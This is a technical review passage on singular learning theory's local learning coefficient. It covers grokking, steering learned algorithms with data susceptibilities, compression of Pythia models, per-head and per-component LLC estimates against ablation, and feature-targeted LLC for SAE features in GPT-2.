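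They note that the generalising formula is a reference value, and that a trained network might effectively use fewer than K distinct units. To get below even the upper limit for memorisation, the network would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 units. That is possible, but they also found that the final LLC estimate grew in proportion to K, although networks of every width generalised. They concluded that wider networks are not just the small solution with redundant units added. The two findings are compatible only if the number of units in use grows with the width but stays at or below about a third of the total.

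The experiments confirm that the final estimate grows linearly with both p and K, but they can't confirm the size of the coefficient because changing γ alone altered the estimates by orders of magnitude. The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking is therefore empirical, and the formulas don't yet explain the fall.

### Using the LLC to influence which algorithm a network learns

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to change the LLC rather than just track it. They ask which training data would make a network more likely to learn one solution than another when both fit the data perfectly.

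Their task, taken from Li and colleagues, is to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leaves out every wrongly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((", so two rules give the right answer for all the training strings. The Nested rule checks the order of the parentheses, while the Equal-Count rule only counts them. The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned, because a Nested network rejects them and scores near 1, while an Equal-Count network accepts them and scores near 0.

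When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner with enough data favours the one with the lower LLC. Raising the LLC of an unwanted solution should therefore make a learner less likely to choose it. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that SGD is only hypothesised to share this preference.

They proceed as follows:

1. Take trained networks that implement each rule, and sample parameters around them as in LLC estimation.
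2. For each training string, estimate how giving it more weight would change the LLC. This quantity is called a susceptibility. It is minus the covariance, over the sampled parameters, between the rise in average loss and the amount by which the loss on that string exceeds the average.
3. Look for strings whose susceptibilities differ most between the two solutions. If the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large, the best change in a string's weight for promoting Nested is proportional to its susceptibility at Equal-Count minus its susceptibility at Nested.
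4. Generate more strings of the same kind, add them to the training data and train new networks from scratch.

Measurements on 30 networks revealed two recognisable kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end, and they had high susceptibility at Nested solutions. "Almost equal" strings have one extra pair of opening or closing parentheses, and the running count of closing parentheses exceeds that of opening ones for much of the string. Wang and Murfet chose the "almost equal" strings for their high susceptibility at Equal-Count solutions. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding these strings gives the network no direct evidence of which rule is right.

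They then estimated the LLC of 15 existing networks on each dataset and trained 100 new networks per dataset:

| Training data | LLC of Nested networks | LLC of Equal-Count networks | Mean accuracy of new networks on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested strings | clearly higher | nearly unchanged | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | much lower | slightly lower | 0.497 |

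With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as predicted. More almost-equal strings shifted the results towards Nested, also as predicted. Wang and Murfet had meant this second change to raise the LLC for Equal-Count networks, but the LLC fell for both kinds. It fell further for Nested, so the difference between the two coefficients still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not be accurate for changes of this size.

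This is the strongest evidence so far that differences in the LLC can help predict what SGD will learn. Both rules fit every training string, so the task equalizes the loss by design. But the experiment did not hold weight norm or curvature fixed, and a drop in average curvature could also lower the LLC estimate.

Another, more direct explanation of the results is that each kind of string may give the network practice in one of the two rules. An almost-nested string has no error until the end, so a network learns to reject it by comparing the total counts. An almost-equal string has nearly matching counts but is clearly out of order, so checking the order is an easier way to reject it. One could try to separate this effect from that of the LLC by looking for strings on which the two explanations predict different outcomes.

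### Description length for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues base their compression experiments on a version of the minimum description length principle that applies to singular models. They imagine a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture but not its weights. The sender transmits a probability distribution that the network can represent, and then the data, encoded using that distribution. They define the code's excess length as how much longer this whole message is than the data encoded using the true distribution.

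The two parties first agree on a finite list of distributions. Every distribution that the network can represent must lie within a tolerance ε of one on the list, as measured by KL divergence. The sender then picks the listed distribution closest to the best fit. Its code has length

log(total volume of parameter space / volume of parameters that give nearly this distribution)

so distributions that many parameter settings produce get short codes. With ε proportional to 1/n for n data points, the imprecision adds only a bounded amount to the length of the encoded data. By the volume law, the total excess length then has the same leading terms as the complexity penalty in the free energy formula, λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n. For a regular model with 1,000 parameters and a million data points, the leading term is about 6,900 nats, or 10,000 bits. For a singular model with the same number of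 parameters and λ = 50, it is about 1,000 bits.

The theorem shows that such a code exists if the data points are independent and the network can represent their true distribution exactly, but it doesn't provide a practical way to compress a network. For practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument about quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values.

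If the spacing is h, rounding divides the d-dimensional parameter space into cells with a volume of roughly h^d. Requiring a cell to be no larger than the basin gives h^d ≤ ε^λ, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of bits per weight is then about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

so a network with a higher LLC should need more bits. But a cell with the same volume as the basin need not fit inside it. The elongated basin with curvatures of 100 and 0.01 has an area of 0.063 at ε = 0.01, the same as a square with sides of 0.25. In the steep direction, the basin extends only 0.014 either side of the minimum, so rounding to a grid this coarse would usually take the weights out of it.

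### How well the LLC predicts compression in the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at various points between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each saved model, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 nats. An increase of 0.5 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls by 39 per cent. Before rounding, they clipped the weights to a range chosen to minimize the damage.

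Models with higher LLC estimates needed more levels. For each model size, a straight line fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98 over a selected range of checkpoints. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves. Setting the range of the levels by the largest weight, instead of optimizing it, gave worse fits.

They also compressed models in other ways:

| Method | What it does | Result |
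|---|---|---|
| Factorization | Replaces weight matrices by products of smaller ones | Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the largest model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Adds larger errors to larger weights | Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less |
| Noise of equal size on all weights | Adds errors regardless of weight size | No simple relationship |
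| Pruning | Removes random attention heads, then retrains for 1,000 steps | Curves too irregular to compare with the LLC |

Factorization keeps only the largest singular values of a matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, keeping 100 of them reduces the number of parameters from a million to 200,100. Factorization and rounding compress a network very differently, so their broad agreement is useful.

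Urdshals and colleagues see the results as an independent check on LLC estimates for large transformers, whose true coefficients are unknown. The check's main weakness is that both the LLC and the number of rounding levels change with training time. The LLC rose smoothly during training in all but the smallest models, and the number of rounding levels followed similar curves. Any two quantities that rise smoothly together will correlate strongly. For example, the logarithm and the square root of the step number have an R² of 0.97 when sampled every 10,000 steps from 10,000 to 90,000. A better test would compare models of the same size, at the same step and loss, that were trained in different ways.

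The study did not control for loss or weight norm, which both change during training. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the size of the weights explain the unclear results with equal noise. The number of rounding levels also depends on weight size, because it equals the range of the weights divided by the spacing between levels.

They also did not control for curvature, which could account for much of the agreement. Rounding to a spacing of h gives each weight an error with a variance of about h²/12. In a quadratic basin, this raises the expected loss by h²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. The LLC estimates used a strong pull towards the trained weights (γ = 300, with nβ = 30). With these settings, the estimate in directions with curvature well below 10 is approximately 0.05 times the sum of the curvatures. To the extent that most of the curvature lies in such directions,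 both measurements reflect the trace, so they could agree closely even if neither measured the true learning coefficient.

The formula also gives too few bits per weight to match the measurements. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ can't exceed d/2, so the formula gives at most half a bit per weight. The coarsest grid that the rounding method allows counts as 2 bits, so the constants that the argument leaves out must matter a great deal at this tolerance. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. Urdshals and colleagues instead describe the fits as linear in the number of levels itself, though the two are hard to tell apart over a short range.

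The results are good evidence that LLC estimates can predict tolerance to compression within a training run, but much weaker evidence that the theory of singular models explains why.

### Why a wide basin need not mean a short program

Even a perfect measurement of the LLC might not show how simple a network's algorithm is. An algorithm can tolerate errors in its weights because it has few parts that need to be right, or because it has extra parts that correct errors. Both make the basin wide, but the extra parts also make the program longer.

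Suppose a network stores 100 yes-or-no values as weights that should each be 0 or 1, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors in these values. Each weight contributes 1/2 to the coefficient, so λ is 50. Now add a step that passes each value x through the function

3x² − 2x³

before the network uses it. This function leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and has a slope of zero at both, so it pulls nearby values towards the correct one. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.028, and applying the function again reduces it to 0.0023. The loss now rises as the fourth power of an error in a weight, so each weight contributes only 1/4, and λ falls to 25. A second correction step lowers it to 12.5.

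The new program does everything the old one did and adds a correction step. Written out exactly, the old program takes 100 bits for the stored values, and the new one takes the same 100 bits plus a description of the correction step. Any weights in that step raise λ by at most 1/2 each. With one correction step and ten such weights, λ is at most 30, still well below 50.

This is consistent with the theorem about description length, which concerns how precisely the sender has to specify the weights. Error correction reduces the precision needed, but a low λ doesn't show that the network has learned a short algorithm. Skalse's criticism and the example of the random table with a low λ support a related point, but they rely on unusual ways of assigning functions to parameters. Error correction is a more ordinary possibility, because a network could benefit from it whenever its internal values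 are noisy.

The compression experiments can't show which explanation applies to Pythia. Rounding, added noise and factorization all introduce errors into the weights, and a network would tolerate these better if it either corrected errors or used a simpler algorithm. A more informative experiment would use a task whose algorithms are known, such as modular addition or checking parentheses, and compare networks that implement the same algorithm with different amounts of error correction.

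## The learning coefficient of one component, compared with ablation

An LLC estimate for a whole network doesn't show which parts it comes from, so researchers have estimated the coefficient for one attention head or MLP at a time and compared the results with the effect of ablating the same component. The two measurements partly agree. But in the most detailed comparison so far, ordinary curvature accounts for nearly all of the coefficient estimate, and much of the agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares.

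### Restricting the weights or the data

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) define two restricted versions of the LLC in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The weight-refined LLC applies the volume law to one component's weights alone, with all other weights fixed at their trained values. In practice, SGLD runs as usual but updates only that component's weights.

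The data-refined LLC keeps the network the same but computes the loss on chosen data, such as computer code. Restricting both the weights and the data gives, for instance, the LLC of a single attention head on code.

Changing the data can worsen one of the estimator's known problems, because a network trained on mixed text is unlikely to be at a minimum of its loss on code alone.

### Why component coefficients need not add up

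Suppose x is the only weight of one component, y is the only weight of another, and the loss is (x + y)². The joint coefficient is ½. With y fixed at 0, the loss is x², which also has a coefficient of ½. The coefficient for y with x fixed is ½ too. The component coefficients add to 1, twice the joint value, because both reflect the same constraint on x + y.

The sum of the components' coefficients can also be lower than the joint coefficient. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a network that outputs a + b − ab, with trained weights a = b = 1. When one weight is held at 1, the output is 1 whatever the other weight is, so each component, here a single weight, has a coefficient of 0. When both weights can move, the squared error is (a − 1)²(b − 1)², and the joint coefficient is ½. Ablating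 one weight at a time also misses this interaction, because the output changes from 1 to 0 only when both weights are set to zero.

The learning coefficient of a single component can be unrelated to the effect of ablating it. Suppose a component has one weight, trained to 1, and the network predicts s times this weight plus Gaussian noise with variance one. The coefficient is ½ for any nonzero s. Setting the weight to zero changes the predictions by s²/2 nats, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10. The coefficient counts the constraints the data place on a component rather than how much the component contributes, which is what ablation measures. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two are correlated in trained networks.

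### Telling types of attention head apart

Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had tracked the LLC of the whole network. They sorted its 16 attention heads by behaviour:

| Type | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Attend to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 1 | Attends almost entirely to the current token |
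| Induction | 2 | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 11 | Help to predict common token sequences, including ones with gaps, such as "prevent … from" |

They then estimated each head's weight-refined LLC throughout training and ran a standard clustering algorithm on the resulting curves. The clusters matched the types. The researchers say they needed the shape of the curves and could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone.

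In the second layer, multigram heads with a higher LLC had memorised more sequences. To count these, Wang and colleagues ablated each head, found the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and counted the distinct patterns among them. This count reflects how many different patterns a head handles rather than how much the loss rises without it. The second-layer heads with lower LLCs mostly followed simple rules, such as continuing a repeated sequence or closing a bracket. Both results fit the idea that the LLC measures description length.

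At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Ablation supported the distinction, showing that this head mattered more than the other for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters. Its coefficient on code also peaked several thousand steps later than the other's, and ablation confirmed that the head had formed later.

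In another test, Wang and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple sequences. During training, the first-layer multigram heads' coefficients on this text fell relative to their coefficients on ordinary text. This led them to guess that these heads were processing simple sequences less and supporting heads in the second layer instead. To test this, they ablated the first-layer multigram heads only in their effect on a second-layer head that closes brackets. By the end of training, this ablation raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones.

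The trace of the Hessian, restricted to one head's weights, also partly separated the types, but its curves were noisier and one induction head looked much like the multigram heads. Ablation scores distinguished several types. The LLC separated the types more clearly than either of these simpler measures, although its sampler needed careful tuning and the trace needed little. Nobody knows the true coefficients of these heads, so Wang and colleagues rely only on the order of the estimates.

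### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested the agreement in a much larger model, Pythia-1B, and identified the circuit before measuring any flatness. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, or 144 components in total. The study uses all 154 training checkpoints that the model's developers released.

The task is to complete strings of nested brackets such as "( [ ] )". Each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An algorithm can solve this by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so the experimenters know the correct value of every intermediate quantity. Pythia-1B learns the task only partly. With four types of bracket, it ranks the correct closing bracket first among all tokens 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal continuations.

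To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated each component and then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80 per cent of its preference for the correct closing bracket. They then used further interventions and an analysis of attention patterns to assign 26 components to five stages. The stages encode the token, update the stack, read off the required bracket type, map that type to a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction.

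They checked the result on new strings. When they removed the 24 dimensions that represent the stack from the outputs of the components that write to it, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random sets of 24 dimensions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the model uses the stack representation.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

To measure flatness near the trained weights, a sampler has to stay near them. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints, using standard settings (γ = 100 and nβ = 636). After only 160 steps, the weights had moved by about three times the root mean square of a weight matrix with the smaller of two step sizes, and seven times with the larger.

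The movement comes almost entirely from the added noise. After s steps of size η, the noise alone spreads each weight by about √(ηs), which is 0.04 for 160 steps of size 0.00001. A typical weight in Pythia-1B is only about 0.02. A longer chain would not solve the problem, because γ = 100 allows a spread of 0.1 in any direction that the loss doesn't constrain.

None of the 48 chains at either step size ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions. With the smaller steps, the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. The trained weights were not a minimum of the loss on bracket strings, so the chain could move to weights with lower loss.

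A stronger pull can keep the weights close to their trained values, but holding them within 5 per cent of their typical size takes a γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the gradient of the loss has almost no influence, and the chain just samples from the Gaussian around the trained weights.

### Measuring only where predictions are preserved

Ji and colleagues therefore define a region in advance and discard any sample outside it. To be in the region, a changed component must meet these conditions:

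- The KL divergence from the original model's predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
- The ordinary loss changes by at most 0.1 nats.
- Accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points.
- No weight matrix or bias vector moves by more than half its typical size.

The limits on predictions apply both to closing brackets and to all tokens, and they must also hold a quarter of the way and halfway to the sampled weights. Like Scherlis and Belrose, Ji and colleagues use the KL divergence from the original predictions as their loss, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of that loss.

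Each sample adds a random displacement to a component's weights, with a standard deviation r measured as a fraction of the weights' typical size. At r = 0.025, almost all samples fall in the region. At r = 0.2, only about half of the combinations of component and checkpoint have all their samples in the region.

Within the region, the average rise in loss is close to

A·r² + B·r⁴

where A is half the trace of the component's Fisher matrix. The quartic coefficient B is positive if the loss rises faster than its quadratic approximation and negative if it rises more slowly. Odd powers of r cancel because displacements in opposite directions are equally likely. When nβ is small enough that the sampler barely favours low loss, multiplying the two terms by nβ gives the Fisher and quartic parts of the LLC estimate.

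To isolate B, they subtract four times the average rise at r/2 from the average rise at r. The quadratic terms cancel, leaving ¾B·r⁴. For the MLP in the third layer of the final checkpoint, A is 0.506 and B is 1.215. At r = 0.1, the Fisher part of the rise is 0.0051 and the quartic part is 0.00012, or 2.4 per cent of the Fisher part. Doubling r quadruples this ratio.

For most components the share is even smaller. At r = 0.1, the loss typically differed from its quadratic approximation by 0.65 per cent. With much larger values of nβ and a smaller r, the quartic correction was typically 0.03 per cent of the estimate. In theory, the learning coefficient differs from curvature because it is sensitive to directions where the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, but in this region that sensitivity made almost no difference to the estimate.

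### Why the count of constrained directions keeps growing

The loss is almost quadratic in the region, so the estimate counts directions with curvature above a cutoff. The cutoff here is about 1/(nβr²), which falls as nβ rises. If the spectrum had a clear gap, the estimate would level off once the cutoff fell inside it, and that plateau would be a natural value for the coefficient.

Ji and colleagues estimated the Fisher spectrum of every component at every checkpoint with Lanczos quadrature and found no such plateau. At the final checkpoint, the estimate grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in nβr² from 10⁴ to 10⁶. The next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. The spectrum has no gap, and its eigenvalues extend down to about 10⁻⁹, so a lower cutoff always admits more directions. Growth speeds up because most eigenvalues are very small.

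For a typical head, the estimate at nβr² = 10⁶ is about 2,000. The head has 2.1 million parameters, so its coefficient could be anything up to about a million. Reaching nβr² = 10⁸ with r = 0.1 and the usual choice of β would take about 260 billion examples, and the estimate would still be growing. An LLC estimate for such a component therefore depends as much on the chosen cutoff as on the component.

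### Does flatness follow the effect of ablation?

Ji and colleagues ablated each component by setting its output weights to zero, and measured the effect as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. They then calculated the partial correlation between changes in this effect and changes in the Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for changes in loss, weight size and training step. The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and 97 per cent of the correlations were positive.

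Much of this reflects a trend across the model. Replacing each component's own ablation effect with the median effect of all components gave almost the same correlation. Two other measures were more specific to the component:

| Measure | Own ablation effect | Median effect of all components | Effect of a random other component | Own effect, 26 circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
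| Count of constrained directions at nβr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The gain Fisher is the curvature of the loss when one scales a component's whole output up or down. It agrees best with ablation, but it is close to being a small ablation itself, because it follows the single direction in parameter space along which ablation moves the weights to zero. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no correlation with the ablation effect. Ablation thus tracks curvature along that one direction much better than flatness over all directions.

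The count comes closest to what the learning coefficient is supposed to measure, but it is the least informative about the components that carry out the task. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by having larger effects along directions that the data already constrain. The trace reflects this growth, but the count doesn't. The same happens in the example with the factor s, where a larger s increases the ablation effect while the coefficient stays at ½.

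A component's flatness also depends heavily on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models for 33 components, with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. On average, a component's own weights accounted for 21 per cent of the change in its Fisher trace, the layers before it for 35 per cent, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers, for 44 per cent. Late in training, changes in a component's input raised its trace, although changes in its own weights alone would have lowered it. A change in a component's flatness therefore doesn't show that the component itself has learned something.

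Adding up individual results was misleading for components with overlapping roles. Ablating all eight first-layer heads together had a far larger effect than the sum of ablating each one. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). The heads' joint LLC estimate was 3.90, only 5.8 per cent below the sum of their separate estimates. The overlap lowers the coefficient, as it does for (x + y)², but by much too little to indicate how strongly the heads compensate for each other.

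### From synthetic brackets to natural text

Ji and colleagues also tested whether components with a higher LLC estimate at the final checkpoint have a larger ablation effect. On the synthetic strings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.64 over all components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. These LLC estimates came from a sampler that accepts or rejects each step, so they avoid the problems of SGLD. Their rank correlation with the Fisher trace was 0.997, so the Fisher trace would have worked just as well for this comparison.

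On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was −0.18. Reducing each component's output by only 1 per cent gave a similar result, 0.19, so the large size of the change made by ablation doesn't explain the drop. But the natural test had 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and nobody had identified the circuit that handles brackets in natural text.

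The result also depends on the units. When the random displacements had the same absolute size for every weight, instead of being proportional to typical weight size, the correlations were 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. For natural text, this changes the conclusion from almost no agreement to moderate agreement. The rescaling problem therefore also arises within a single network, where the choice of units affects which components look flat.

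### What follows for earlier estimates

The displacement results cast doubt on LLC estimates for other large models. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 for the Pythia family, which allows a spread of about 0.06 in unconstrained directions, more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Their sampler adapts its step sizes and may have moved the weights less, but Ji and colleagues didn't test it. Anyone reporting such an estimate could resolve this doubt by also reporting how far the weights moved and how much the predictions changed.

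An estimate can look reasonable even when the chain has moved too far. Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD on the full model at all 154 checkpoints, with a much weaker pull than Urdshals and colleagues used. At the final checkpoint, the average sampled loss on closing brackets was 10.6 nats, compared with 1.4 for the trained model and 10.8 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. When sampling degrades the model this much, the sampled loss is roughly the same at every checkpoint, so the estimate rises because the trained model's loss falls. Over all of training, the estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with the trained model's loss, but after step 2,000 a constant sampled loss accounts for less than half of the variation in the estimate.

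For individual components, these wide-ranging estimates still tracked how well the model represented the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, even after controlling for loss and weight size, while none of the local measures did. But the wide-ranging estimates describe how the model breaks down under large changes, not the shape of its basin. Similarly, the clusters Wang and colleagues found remain informative about head types, whether or not the sampler stayed close to the trained weights.

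Ji and colleagues studied one model on one task, which limits what the correlations can show. The 154 checkpoints come from a single training run, so they are not independent, and another run might have a different shared trend. Repeating the measurements on new bracket strings gave the same median correlation for 33 components, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the chosen strings, but this check used the same model and task. Bracket matching also has a known algorithm with exact intermediate values, unlike most of what a language model does. Ji and colleagues never changed a component's flatness directly, so the results can't show that flatness affects the component's role or that the role affects flatness.

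### From a component to a single unit

Sampling can become less reliable as the component gets smaller. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, SGLD gave a stable estimate for an MLP block but a negative one for a single inactive unit. One likely reason is that a small coefficient corresponds to a small rise in loss. With nβ = 1,000, a coefficient of 1/6 means an average rise of only 0.00017, which sampling errors can easily hide.

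*Measuring Dead Directions* replaces sampling with a scan along one direction. An inactive unit has incoming and outgoing weights close to zero. Suppose both sets of weights grow in proportion to a distance t. For small inputs, a GELU unit's activation is roughly proportional to its input, and the outgoing weights multiply it by t again, so the unit's output grows as t². The output of a squared ReLU unit grows as t³. The loss rises as the square of the output, which is t⁴ for GELU and t⁶ for squared ReLU, so the direction contributes 1/4 to the learning coefficient for GELU and 1/6 for squared ReLU.

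If the output grows as t^k, the Fisher information along the direction grows as t^(2k−2). The scan measures the Fisher information at a series of distances, and the slope on a log-log plot gives k. In a transformer block with GELU units, a scan along the inactive direction, which combined many weights, gave k = 1.95, close to the expected 2, while a scan along a single weight gave 1.26.

The scan works only if a researcher already knows which direction to examine, and the contributions of several directions can't always be added together. The coefficient of x² + y⁴ is the sum of ½ and ¼, but the coefficient of x²y⁴ is ¼, the smaller of the two. So even a researcher who measured every direction separately would need to know how the directions interact to calculate a component's coefficient.

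## The learning coefficient of one feature: sparse autoencoder features against random directions

A feature has no weights of its own, so measuring its flatness means changing the loss instead of restricting the weights. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions* (Dabbah and Boag, 2024) defines the feature-targeted LLC (FT-LLC) by replacing the network's output and loss with versions that register only changes in one feature, then estimating the LLC as usual. In the paper's experiment, SAE features had higher FT-LLCs than random directions, with very little overlap in one version of the measure.

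The study is a post on the forum LessWrong, dated 19 July 2024. Dabbah and Boag describe it as the exploratory phase of a project. They planned larger experiments, but LessWrong listed no follow-up by them as of October 2026.

### Features and the weights that compute them

Researchers generally expect a feature to represent some interpretable property of the input and to affect the model's output. Dabbah and Boag add that a particular part of the network should compute the feature, so the weights responsible for it should be localized. Researchers usually evaluate a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest, or by changing its value and observing the effect on the output, but neither method tests for localization.

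Weights that don't affect a feature add nothing to its learning coefficient. Suppose a feature's value depends on 80 weights, no change in one of them can cancel a change in another, and the loss rises quadratically in each. The coefficient is then 40, even if the network has another 100 million weights. It would be the same whether the 80 weights all belonged to one MLP or were scattered over nine layers. The coefficient therefore measures how many constraints a feature places on the weights, which is only indirect evidence of localization.

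Dabbah and Boag expected features to differ from other directions, but they weren't sure which would have the higher coefficient, and they ran the experiment partly to find out.

They chose SAE features because researchers had already studied them extensively, and because SAE training uses only the activations of one layer. An ablation measures the effect on later layers, while one version of the FT-LLC depends only on the earlier weights. If all three methods pick out the same directions, that is some evidence that they detect the same thing.

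### One direction, three losses

Each version of the FT-LLC compares the trained network with a copy whose weights the sampler has changed. Take a direction d of length one in the residual stream. The projection of an activation vector onto d is the feature's value at that token. Suppose these values have a standard deviation of 2 over the whole dataset, and that on a text of four tokens they are as follows:

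| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with the trained weights | 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Value with the changed weights | 0.9 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 2.6 |
| Squared change after thresholding at 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Change without a threshold | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

**The functional FT-LLC** measures changes in the feature's value itself. It first sets every value below a threshold to zero to ignore small fluctuations. With the threshold at one standard deviation, the feature's value at tokens 1 and 3 is zero under both sets of weights. The squared changes at tokens 2 and 4 add up to 0.05. The loss is based on these squared changes over all the texts and doesn't depend on what later layers do with the feature.

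**The behavioral FT-LLC** measures how changes in the feature's value affect the network's predictions. It uses the projection without a threshold. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network with the changed weights and record the feature's value at every token.
2. Run the network with the trained weights up to the layer being studied.
3. Move each activation vector along d until its projection equals the recorded value. At token 2, this means subtracting 0.2 × d.
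4. Run the remaining layers with the trained weights, and compute the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones.

Changing the weights usually alters other parts of the activation vector too, but this procedure discards those changes. For example, let the activation at token 2 be (3.0, 1.0) in the trained network and (2.8, 1.7) in the changed network. If d is (1, 0), the later layers receive (2.8, 1.0).

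If there are only two possible next tokens, and the change in the feature's value moves their probabilities from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.55 and 0.45, the KL divergence is about 0.005 nats. If later layers ignored a direction, its loss would be zero however the weights changed, so its behavioral coefficient would be zero even if its functional coefficient were high.

**The natural FT-LLC** carries over the feature's value in the same way but uses the model's ordinary loss, shifted to be zero at the trained weights. In the two-token example, this loss rises by 0.087 if the first token is correct and falls by 0.118 if the second is. The average change would again be 0.005 if the original probabilities were exactly right, but if they were wrong, the changed weights could have a lower average loss than the trained ones.

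The trained weights therefore need not be a minimum of the natural loss, and Dabbah and Boag did not test this version. They expected it to work in practice, because extensive training should leave few ways to lower the average loss. But Wang and colleagues point out that there is no clear practical way to check whether trained weights are at a minimum. The functional and behavioral versions avoid this problem, because their losses are zero at the trained weights and can't be negative.

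The functional and behavioral versions both depend only on weights before the chosen layer, but the behavioral version emphasizes changes that later layers respond to strongly. In theory, this emphasis affects the constant in the volume law, not the exponent, as long as every change in the feature's value affects the predictions to second order. The exact behavioral coefficient would then equal the exact functional coefficient without a threshold. Estimates can still differ because they depend on the scale of the loss.

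Researchers usually intervene on an SAE feature by changing its strength in the SAE's sum and keeping every other strength fixed, which requires knowing all the other directions. Dabbah and Boag wanted to analyse a feature in isolation, so they instead move the activation along d and keep everything perpendicular to d fixed. Because SAE directions overlap, this also changes the projections onto other features.

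### The model and the directions

Dabbah and Boag tested the functional and behavioral versions on the 768-dimensional residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They compared the first 500 decoder directions of an existing SAE with 500 random directions, all scaled to length one. The decoder is the part of the SAE that turns feature strengths back into activations. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular SAE direction, with a typical absolute cosine of about 0.04.

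Random directions are a useful control because they score almost as well as learned SAE directions on some tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with directions fixed at random values scored 0.71 on a test of how well single features predict known concepts, compared with 0.77 for fully trained SAEs.

Dabbah and Boag used 213 sequences of 32 tokens from the Pile (6,816 tokens in total). For the functional version, they set the threshold for each direction to one standard deviation of the projections onto it. They did not try to optimize this choice.

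They measured projections, whereas an SAE computes feature strengths with a separate set of encoder weights and sets most of those strengths to zero. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) describes a public set of SAEs with about 25,000 features per layer. At layer 9, an average of 71 features (0.3 per cent) are active on each token. By comparison, about 16 per cent of projections would exceed the threshold if they were normally distributed around zero. The functional FT-LLC may therefore include many tokens on which an SAE would set the feature's strength to zero.

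### Settings for the sampler

Dabbah and Boag estimated the coefficients with the SGLD method of Lau and colleagues. For each version of the FT-LLC, they tried 32 combinations of sampler settings and hand-picked one that gave nice-looking curves. This is common practice, but a smooth curve doesn't show that the sampler stayed close to the trained weights. Estimating 500 coefficients took about 25 minutes on eight graphics cards, or 24 seconds of one card's time per coefficient.

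Dabbah and Boag had difficulty finding settings that worked, especially for the functional version, where gradients often exploded. They therefore replaced each loss L with log(1 + L), which shrinks large losses (10,000 becomes 9.2) but barely changes small ones (0.01 becomes 0.00995). The bottom of the basin therefore stays nearly the same, and so does the learning coefficient.

The logarithm also divides the gradient by 1 + L, which prevents very large steps. With a loss of w⁴, nβ = 1,000 and a step size of 0.0001, a chain that starts at w = 4 diverges. With log(1 + w⁴), the first step, ignoring noise, moves the chain only to 3.95.

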